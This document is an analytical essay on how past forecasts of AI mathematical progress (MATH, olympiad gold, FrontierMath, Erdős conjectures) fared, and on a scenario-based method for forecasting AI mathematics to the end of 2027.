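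Forecasts improved after this shock. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a forecast for the following June. The actual score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he was slightly too optimistic. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines predictions from the public, did about as well. Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than his number. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he says he forgot that larger models usually train on more data and underestimated how much it would help to train a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions.

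### Olympiad gold by 2025

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, where superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%.

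Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed the same question in November 2021. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gives 8% to an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and puts Yudkowsky at 16% or more. They staked credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

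if AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

if it does not: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Yudkowsky won one bit of credit, meaning that an observer who had trusted both men equally could now give him twice the weight, although Christiano thought two quick guesses hardly justified that much. Neither man had expected a gold medal. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, came closer than either researcher. Their market stood at 58% in early 2022, until one reader who thought that was far too high bet it down to 40%.

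Christiano's narrower prediction did better. He estimated a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, and both systems that won gold in 2025 failed to solve that year's hardest problem.

### FrontierMath, where some forecasts were too fast

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, the overall median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that forecasts erred in opposite directions before and after OpenAI announced o3, whose reported score raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final result before the announcement and around 10% too high after it.

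Other forecasts overshot by more. Early forecasts in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) and midyear prices in Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025* were 14 to 25 points too high. The Epoch analyst who reviewed the survey had expected a score clearly above 50% and considered 75% reasonable because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks he read too much into o3's jump. OpenAI had measured o3's 25% score itself, and Epoch's best figure for the model was closer to 19%.

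By late October, expectations had reversed, and traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* gave a 57% chance that the score would end the year below 35%. The best single run at that point had scored 29%, but two record-setting models came out before the New Year.

Manifold traders correctly predicted the range of the best published score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at the end of 2025, though the best public model could probably already score much higher. On 30 October, traders in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* considered 10–20% the most likely range, with a probability of 50%, and by 13 December that probability had risen to 61%. The best published score was Gemini 3 Pro's 19%, and one more correct answer would have put it above 20%. GPT-5.2 Pro was already public by the deadline and scored 31% when Epoch tested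 it in January.

The same kind of market for 2026 underestimated the best score. On 9 May, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 57% chance to a year-end score between 60% and 80%, and a 4% chance to one of 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% four months later.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of 339 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that these experts' median forecast for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 was a score of 75% by 2030. The best score they had been shown was 19%. Only 23% of them expected 90% or more, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, on the corrected edition of the test.

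Experts disagreed much more about the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, with the middle half of estimates running from 10% to 50% for 2030 and from 30% to 81% for 2040. The question is still open because mathematicians have not finished judging the Riemann proof. If they accept it, the event will have happened about four years before the 2030 forecast date.

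The panel also underestimated progress in coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had reached that score on one set of the test's problems before the institute published the forecast.

### Long range against short range

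Arranged by how far ahead people were looking, the forecasts show a clear pattern.

| Looking ahead | Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Expert panel: FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 87% in June 2026 | Too slow |
| 46 months | Hypermind: MATH in June 2025 | Just over 50% | Passed in June 2022 | Too slow |
| 44 months | Christiano: olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% chance | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
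| 3 years | Superforecasters: olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| 12 months | AI Digest survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| 11 months | Steinhardt: MATH in June 2023 | Slightly above the result | 69.6% | About right |
| 10 months | Hypermind: MATH in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| 10 months | Metaculus: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% | Too fast |
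| 8 months | Manifold: Tier 4, end of 2026 | Probably 60–80% | 97.6% by September | Too slow |
| 5 months | Manifold: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 55.1% | 40.7% | Too fast |
| 2 months | Manifold: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Probably below 35% | 40.7% | Too slow |
| 2 months | Manifold: Tier 4, end of 2025 | Probably 10–20% | 19% | About right |

Every forecast that looked three or more years ahead predicted progress that was too slow, while those that looked a year or less ahead missed in both directions. Forecasters leaned the right way on two other short-range questions. In March 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) gave an 18% chance of a 40% score within two months, which did not happen. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI*, they leaned towards AI having solved at most one of the FrontierMath Open Problems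 by 1 May 2026.

The long-range record contains perhaps two or three independent surprises, fewer than its number of rows. Two rows describe the same gold medals, and reasoning models led to both those medals and the rise in FrontierMath scores. The two MATH forecasts failed at the same time, when Minerva appeared.

Some long-range questions can also be scored today only because progress was fast. If a forecast expects a milestone in 2030, it can be shown to be too slow in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030. Early counts of such questions will therefore overstate how often forecasters underestimated progress. The olympiad and MATH forecasts don't have this bias because their dates have passed, and they were still too slow.

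### Specialists and generalists

Domain experts did better than superforecasters on AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Across four AI benchmarks, including the olympiad, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters assigned 9.7%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from climate to nuclear weapons. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so a general reluctance to predict change doesn't explain their low AI forecasts.

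*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Steinhardt's reviews, in which machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year while superforecasters' predictions remained too low. Steinhardt suspects that more of the experts had heard of Minerva, which appeared shortly before the tournament's first forecasts were due, and this may explain part of their advantage.

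Optimism could explain the rest of the advantage, since people who habitually expect fast progress will look well informed when progress is fast. The AI Digest survey helps test this because the benchmark results of 2025 were close to what its respondents expected overall. Respondents who thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030 made higher forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. Expertise probably helps, but these records are not enough to determine how much of the advantage came from knowledge.

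### Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters in 2021 allowed for scores climbing faster through the middle of a test, and their predictions were still far too low. They expected 12.7% in June 2022 and 50% in June 2025. Between the starting score of 6.9% and that 50%, a straight line in log-odds passes through about 11.5% in June 2022, while a straight line on a percentage scale passes through about 16%. The 12.7% forecast is closer to the log-odds line, so the miss doesn't fit the popular explanation that people underestimate progress because they extend a straight percentage line.

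Traders in Manifold's 2026 Tier 4 market seem to have expected progress to slow. The record score had risen from 6.3% in July 2025 to 31% in January 2026. If it kept rising at the same rate until December, it would reach roughly 75% when extrapolated in percentage points, or a little over 90% in log-odds. The market's median in February was about 64%, lower than either projection.

Extrapolation can also look more reliable after the event than it would have before. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from the 20-minute tasks that o3 could complete 80% of the time. It assumes nine more months of progress inside the labs, with a doubling every three months, and arrives at 160 minutes. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so gold looks likely. But the post initially takes a doubling time of four months, which would give only 95 minutes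 and make gold about as likely as not. One commenter suspects the numbers were adjusted to fit the result.

More of the large errors occurred because forecasters did not anticipate a change of method. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review recalls that the forecasters of 2021 had results only from GPT-2 and GPT-3, tested without step-by-step reasoning. Minerva reasoned in steps and had been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. In the olympiad discussion, Christiano and his readers mostly considered whether specialised solvers could work through enough geometry and algebra problems, but general language models won the medals. Better software around a model can also raise scores substantially. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that solved 48% of the original Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was built on, solved 19%.

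People who noticed a change of method sometimes overreacted, as they did after o3. Manifold's traders made the opposite mistake in October 2025, when they treated the limits of existing models as lasting. Epoch estimated a 70% limit that year, which would have misled anyone who applied it to later models.

### When the terms decide the answer

Some forecasts were right or wrong only because of how the question was worded. The olympiad challenge that Christiano and Yudkowsky started from required an open-source system, and neither gold-winning model was even public. Yudkowsky, however, had said in advance that he meant technical capability, and terms later posted in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* required only a credible announcement about a system built before 15 July 2025. Under the original open-source requirement, the same forecasts would have been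 too early.

The calculator rule mattered similarly for MATH. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code, but Steinhardt's group had designed the problems for solvers without calculators. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the author had declared the prediction wrong, then found on closer inspection that the answer was ambiguous.

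Corrections to a test can matter even more than wording. Epoch later dropped or repaired 19 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. If no correct answer to those 19 could have earned a point, a perfect model could have scored only about 60% on the original edition, and a February forecast of 60–70% was as high as the test allowed. Manifold's rules switch to an updated edition only if it has "comparable difficulty". Traders greatly underestimated progress as measured on the corrected edition, but most of them would have overestimated it on the original, where the best score reported by May was 48%.

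### Using the record after the targets have fallen

Past forecasts give good reason to distrust confident long-range claims that AI will not do a particular piece of mathematics. Well-paid, experienced people gave AI a single-digit percentage chance of winning olympiad gold less than four years before it did. A forecaster who now gives AI a 3% chance of achieving a precisely stated result by 2030 should have a reason that would not also have ruled out the gold medals.

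Past errors do not justify adding a fixed amount to every forecast. An upward correction based on the 2022 miss on MATH would have made the Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath worse, since that forecast was already 25 points too high. Forecasters also adjust after their own mistakes. They adjusted by about the right amount after Minerva and by too much after o3, so an old bias may have disappeared by the time anyone corrects for it.

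The remaining targets also differ because they are open problems. MATH, the olympiad and FrontierMath consist of problems that people had already solved, so forecasters only had to predict when models would catch up. An open problem may need an idea that nobody has had, or be far harder than it looks. The dated forecasts about open problems are too few, and their outcomes too mixed, to show whether people underestimate AI there as well.

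## What a forecast of mathematical capability should assume

Several short-range forecasts of 2025 depended as much on when a model came out, or when someone tested it, as on how fast AI was improving. A forecast for the end of 2027 can separate these factors by estimating five inputs: the measure, whose models count, how many record-setting releases arrive in time, how much each one adds, and how testers run the models. The numbers below illustrate the method and are much less certain than they look.

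### A forecast in five steps

A forecast should first choose a measure. FrontierMath's hardest tier is no longer a useful one, because OpenAI already reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The ECI has no maximum, and its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI gives Astra 166 on the general index, 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The four points between Astra's general and mathematics scores equal more than three months of progress at that rate. The example here uses the general index because its growth rate is the best established. A forecast of the mathematics version could start four points higher and use the same rate, if mathematics keeps improving as fast as everything else.

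A forecaster also has to decide whose models count. The example covers only public models, so a forecast for internal models has to add the company's lead over its public releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* describes ten open problems that an internal version of Astra had solved by 1 August, 33 days before Astra's launch. At 14 points a year, a 33-day lead adds 1.3 points. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, which would add nearly five.

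A forecast should then count the records and their size. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models contains 12 new records in the 635 days from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about seven a year. The best score rose by 25.8 points, an average of 2.2 per record, though single gains ranged from 0.3 (GPT-5 Pro) to 6.0 (o1). With the average rounded to two points, seven records a year add 14 points, which matches the yearly gain in Epoch's fitted line.

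The number of records and the average gain per record have to come from the same list. Leaving out the three gains of less than a point would lower the count to five records a year but raise the average gain to almost three points, so the yearly total would hardly change. Combining five records a year with the full list's average gain of two points would understate progress by more than a quarter.

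Finally, a forecast should allow for the time and money that testing takes. Epoch published Astra's score 13 days after its launch, so a model released in the last two weeks of 2027 may not have a score by the end of the year. Testers' budgets matter too, though more for open problems than for the ECI.

| Step | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | General ECI, last published record | 166 on 3 September 2026 |
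| Whose models | Public only | Nothing to add |
| Time available | To 31 December 2027, less two weeks for testing | 470 days |
| Records in that time | One every 52 days | 9 |
| Gain | 2 points per record | 18 |
| Forecast | 166 + 18 | 184 |

The count starts in September because Astra is the latest record-setter with a published ECI score. The nine records include any set by the November models. Starting the count in December but keeping the September score would omit three months of progress.

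The 12 past gains have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the next nine were independent draws from the same distribution, their sum would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √9 = 4.5 points, which gives a 90% range of roughly 177 to 191. Past records have stayed closer to the line than independent draws would, so this range is probably too wide if the trend holds, but it is too narrow if the trend breaks.

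### Cycle position and a six-week delay

The current position in the release cycle matters more for short forecasts than for long ones. Suppose a new record arrives exactly every 52 days and adds two points. If the last record came today, the next three months would contain one more, on day 52, for a gain of two points. If it came 40 days ago, they would contain two, on days 12 and 64, for a gain of four points. Over two years, both starting points give 14 records and 28 points.

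Gaps between releases are irregular, so knowing how far into a gap we are is less informative than it would be in a regular cycle. In Epoch's list of reasoning models, three gaps lasted more than 60 days, and they continued for another 1, 36 and 44 days after day 60. That averages 27 days, about half the wait from the start of a gap, but three cases are too few to rely on. A forecaster with a three-month deadline can therefore start from the average, about 3.5 points, raise it slightly late in a gap, and change it more only for specific news, such as a launch date or a company's statement that its next model is finished. A forecaster with a two-year deadline can ignore the cycle.

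A delay works the same way. If every company's models arrived six weeks late, the best score on any given day would be lower by

14 × 42 / 365 ≈ 1.6 points

That is less than a new record usually adds. The estimate also assumes that the company never makes up the lost time and that no rival sets the record instead, which is unlikely when only one company has postponed a run. In Epoch's September data, removing every Anthropic model would have lowered the record by only 0.8 points, because GPT-5.5 Pro was close behind Fable 5. After Astra took the lead, removing them would not have changed the record.

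A delay's effect on a benchmark score depends on how hard the benchmark is for the model. On a test with a steepness of 0.2, a model that would have scored 50% would score about 42% if it were 1.6 points weaker, while a model that would have scored 97.6% would lose less than one percentage point. Forecasters could miss a delay by watching a saturated test, or mistake it for a large setback by watching one where models score near 50%.

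### Why index points don't convert into theorems

FrontierMath Erdős shows that the index is only loosely related to success on open problems. Epoch's September scores put GPT-5.5 at about 159, Claude Fable 5 at 162 and Fable 5.1 at 164, but none of them solved any of the benchmark's 68 conjectures. Astra, two points above Fable 5.1, solved two. A given gain on the index therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of solved conjectures. Scores on fixed-answer tests rise more smoothly with the index. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to The Decoder.

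Costs offer a better starting point for forecasting the Erdős score. Adamczewski and Bloom list the cost of every solution Astra found, including those from runs with larger budgets:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| #74, colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| #126, prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| #1, sets with distinct sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
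| #548, trees inside graphs with many edges | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571, possible growth rates for edges in graphs | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls at least fivefold a year. If that held for these proofs, every solution in the table would cost less than $300 by autumn 2027. At Astra's success rates, which come from a handful of attempts, one attempt at each conjecture would solve 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 3.2 of them on average, or about 5% of the 68. A score of 5% in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of new ability, since cheaper computing would let a model no better at mathematics than Astra score roughly that. A score of 15% would be strong evidence if the model had not seen the solutions in training.

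The benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's study lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of proofs. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark existed. A model trained in 2027 may have all 17 solutions in its training data and could score 25% by reproducing them. The 51 conjectures that were still open on 29 October give a cleaner test, but also a harder one, since every attempt on them so far has failed.

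### Three scenarios to the end of 2027

In the first scenario, public releases continue on trend. In the second, companies withhold their best general models while internal work continues at the current pace. In the third, development itself slows, and from January the best score rises by 7 points a year instead of 14. The ECI figures below follow from these assumptions and Epoch's line. The ranges for Erdős problems are judgements based on one model's costs and two months of solutions.

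| By the end of 2027 | Releases continue | Releases stall, internal models advance | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public ECI | About 184 | 168–177 | About 177 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Of the 51 open conjectures, solved by a public model at $300 each | 3–10 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| Of the 51, solved by anyone | 10–25 | 10–25 | 3–10 |
| Claims on famous problems | Several, some from public models | Several, nearly all from AI companies | Fewer, after existing work comes out |

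If releases continue, scores on FrontierMath's old tiers will stay near their maximum, and further progress will show up on harder tests. Official Erdős scores should rise with each strong model. Outsiders would get access to models like those behind the autumn's proofs, so mathematicians could test the companies' claims on problems they choose themselves. More of the famous results should then come from people outside the AI companies.

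If releases stall, the public record may still rise, because a single company's release can raise it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Chinese companies kept releasing models six to 12 months behind the trend, their best public model at the end of 2027 would score about 170 to 177, where Epoch's line stands between December 2026 and June 2027. They might fall further behind if they could no longer learn from new American releases. The public score would stay near 168 all year only if almost every company held back its models.

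In that scenario, results on open problems would keep appearing, but companies would choose which ones to show. The Erdős benchmark could still help, since Epoch tested Astra before its release and might get early access to other models. The clearest sign of a stall would be a growing gap between the number of conjectures anyone has solved and the number public models have solved.

If both slow, the number of announced results would probably fall later than capability growth does, because companies may have unpublished proofs and can spend more on existing models. The Decoder quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who wrote in August that Astra had solved no Millennium Prize Problems "(yet)" and that the company hadn't spent much on each problem. Less than four months later, Alpöge and Claude had their Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A slowdown could therefore already have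 begun even if famous results kept appearing for several months.

FrontierMath's hardest tier looks the same in all three columns, so a forecaster can't use a correct prediction of its score to tell which scenario came true.

### Setting the odds and changing them

Frontier AI companies are unlikely to all stop releasing their best models through separate decisions. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a 30% chance of withholding their best general models through 2027, and decided independently, the probability that all three would do so would be 0.3³, or about 3%. But one law, agreement or serious accident could stop them all. Adding a 10% chance of a common cause raises the total to about 12%. Evidence that companies are already holding back justifies a slightly higher estimate. Sambad English reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they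 had not met its standards for more capable systems.

A single cause could also slow both development and releases. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when companies develop AIs above a given capability level. A law that did this would slow both, while a law that only restricted sales would stall releases. Slower growth in computing power could also slow both, though chips already installed or on order make a sharp drop in 2027 less likely.

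Starting odds of 70% for continued releases, 15% for a stall and 15% for a general slowdown fit this evidence. These are judgements, and a reasonable person could move ten percentage points from one outcome to another. Deciding in advance how events should change the odds matters more than the exact starting values.

Take the 14-week silence that would become unusual in mid-February 2027. A gap that long has about a 6% chance if releases continue as before. Suppose the chance is 80% in a stall and 30% in a general slowdown. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observation and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

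| Scenario | Start | After 14 weeks without a record | After a record within 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases continue | 70% | 20% | 83% |
| Releases stall | 15% | 58% | 4% |
| Both slow | 15% | 22% | 13% |

A period without a new record should change the forecast much more than a new record does, because the favoured scenario already includes new records. A single record is also weak evidence about whether progress is slowing generally, since launches could continue with smaller gains. To check for that kind of slowdown, forecasters should look at the total rise over six months or more.

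Forecasters need evidence from inside the companies to tell a stall from a slowdown. Reports by outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would help most. New proofs would also help if the company disclosed the model's age, the budget and the failed attempts. A spectacular proof from an unreleased model should raise forecasters' estimate of the odds that internal progress is continuing, but it can't distinguish between the first two scenarios, because internal models advance in both.

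The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI should hardly change the odds of any scenario, because it could keep rising for a year in all of them as more mathematicians adopt existing models. Epoch found that this share was 25% in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### Writing a question that has an answer

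Forecasts of "AI solving open problems" need more precise terms than forecasts of test scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Erdős problems had become a common but informal yardstick. The benchmark's short history shows what a forecasting question must specify.

First, a forecast question should name a frozen list of problems and say how to treat any solved before the tested model's training cutoff. It should also say how to count related statements. For example, one problem in FrontierMath Erdős is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The benchmark splits this into three conjectures, that the answer is exactly five, six or seven. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single theorem could count as three solutions and add more than four percentage points to the score.

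The amount of computation a dollar budget allows can change after a forecasting question is written. Epoch ran Astra before OpenAI had published the model's prices, so it calculated costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch later corrected the score, which removed the $405 solution to problem #1. But Astra had been shown the wrong remaining balance while it worked, and might have paced itself differently with the right one.

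Price cuts can bring a proof within a forecast's budget without any improvement in mathematical ability. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output tokens cost 20% less than the original Astra's, and cached input costs 60% less. At a 20% discount, Astra's $363 proof of #548 would cost about $290 and fit the budget. A question about affordability should use current prices, while one about ability should fix the number of tokens, or at least the price list, along with the number of attempts and the working time.

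A forecast has to count failed attempts. OpenAI's ten August solutions used about $2,000 of tokens at Sol's prices, or $200 each, while Epoch's benchmark run cost about $10,000 per solution. Differences between the problems could explain much of that gap, but OpenAI's figure also covers only the tokens that produced the ten solutions, and the company had tried other problems without success.

A question about public models must also specify whether a pre-release version counts, and whether access for approved customers is enough or anyone must be able to buy it. Access can also disappear. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a notice that Fable 5 had become unavailable, followed by one announcing its return. Safeguards can also cause an older model to answer in place of the one under test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the leaderboard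 for one professional-work benchmark dropped nine of Fable 5.2's 122 tasks for this reason, while GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122.

For proofs, the cleanest standard is that Comparator accepts a proof of an exact Lean statement fixed beforehand, with no axioms beyond Lean's usual three. Acceptance by mathematicians is also a legitimate standard, but a forecast that uses it needs to name a judge and set a much later date.

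The date itself should be two dates, one for the model's release and another for the published result. Nor should a question rely only on a website's running total. Epoch updates its list of solved Erdős problems by hand and warns that it may be incomplete. Putting these rules together gives a question like this:

> Of the 51 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures still open on 29 October 2026, how many will a single model prove or disprove under Epoch's protocol of one attempt, $300 at list prices and 72 hours? Anyone must be able to buy access to the model by 31 December 2027, and Epoch must publish the result by 31 January 2028. Solutions that became public before the model's knowledge cutoff do not count.

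Forecasters could also predict how many of the 51 anyone will have solved by the end of 2027, with any model and any budget, as long as Comparator accepts the proof. Making both forecasts would separate progress in public models from progress in private ones.

### How much to trust the trend

The case for extending the trend line is that progress has stayed close to it despite many changes. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the record moved among three companies, training budgets rose and fell, reasoning methods spread, and commentators declared AI stalled after GPT-4.5 and again after GPT-5. Hardly any record in that period was more than two points from a straight line. The trend also held on new data, with Astra scoring within a point of the predicted value. Forecasters who expect a slowdown in 2027 need a stronger cause than those that failed to slow progress before, and a six-week postponement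 at one company is much too small.

The trend's supporters can add that developers have overcome a bottleneck before, by turning from ever larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning. They can also point out that long-range forecasts of AI mathematics have tended to miss such changes of method.

The same chart also supports a wider range. Epoch's line is straight only from September 2024 onwards. Earlier in the series, the pace nearly doubled, at a break that Epoch AI dates to around April 2024. One break in the three and three-quarter years since GPT-4 implies, very roughly, a one-in-four chance of another in the next 13 months. The pace could change in either direction, since AI's growing share of research might speed progress up. Epoch's 90% interval for a record on 1 January 2027 already runs from 166.2 to 176.4. Epoch calculates it by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions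 of the scores and adding the usual scatter of records around it, assuming each time that the line stays straight.

The data also contain almost no examples of the conditions that may matter most in 2027. No binding law had ever stopped a frontier training run, and until autumn 2026 no leading company had announced an open-ended hold on general releases. We therefore can't infer from past gaps between releases how companies will behave under those conditions. Mathematical progress is also hard to predict because one unexpected idea may solve an open problem, or the problem may remain unsolved even after many better models are built. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch in January that AI's mathematical abilities could remain uneven for a long time. An index that averages many tests will hide that unevenness.

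A forecast should be centred near the trend but have a wider range than the trend alone suggests. For the best public ECI score at the end of 2027, the central guess should be a little below 184, because two of the three scenarios fall short of the trend. Weighting the scenarios at 70%, 15% and 15% gives a 90% range of about 170 to 191, and a possible acceleration is a reason to raise the upper end. Forecasts of how many open problems anyone will solve should give less weight to low outcomes, because a halt in public releases would not stop the models that have produced most of the solutions.
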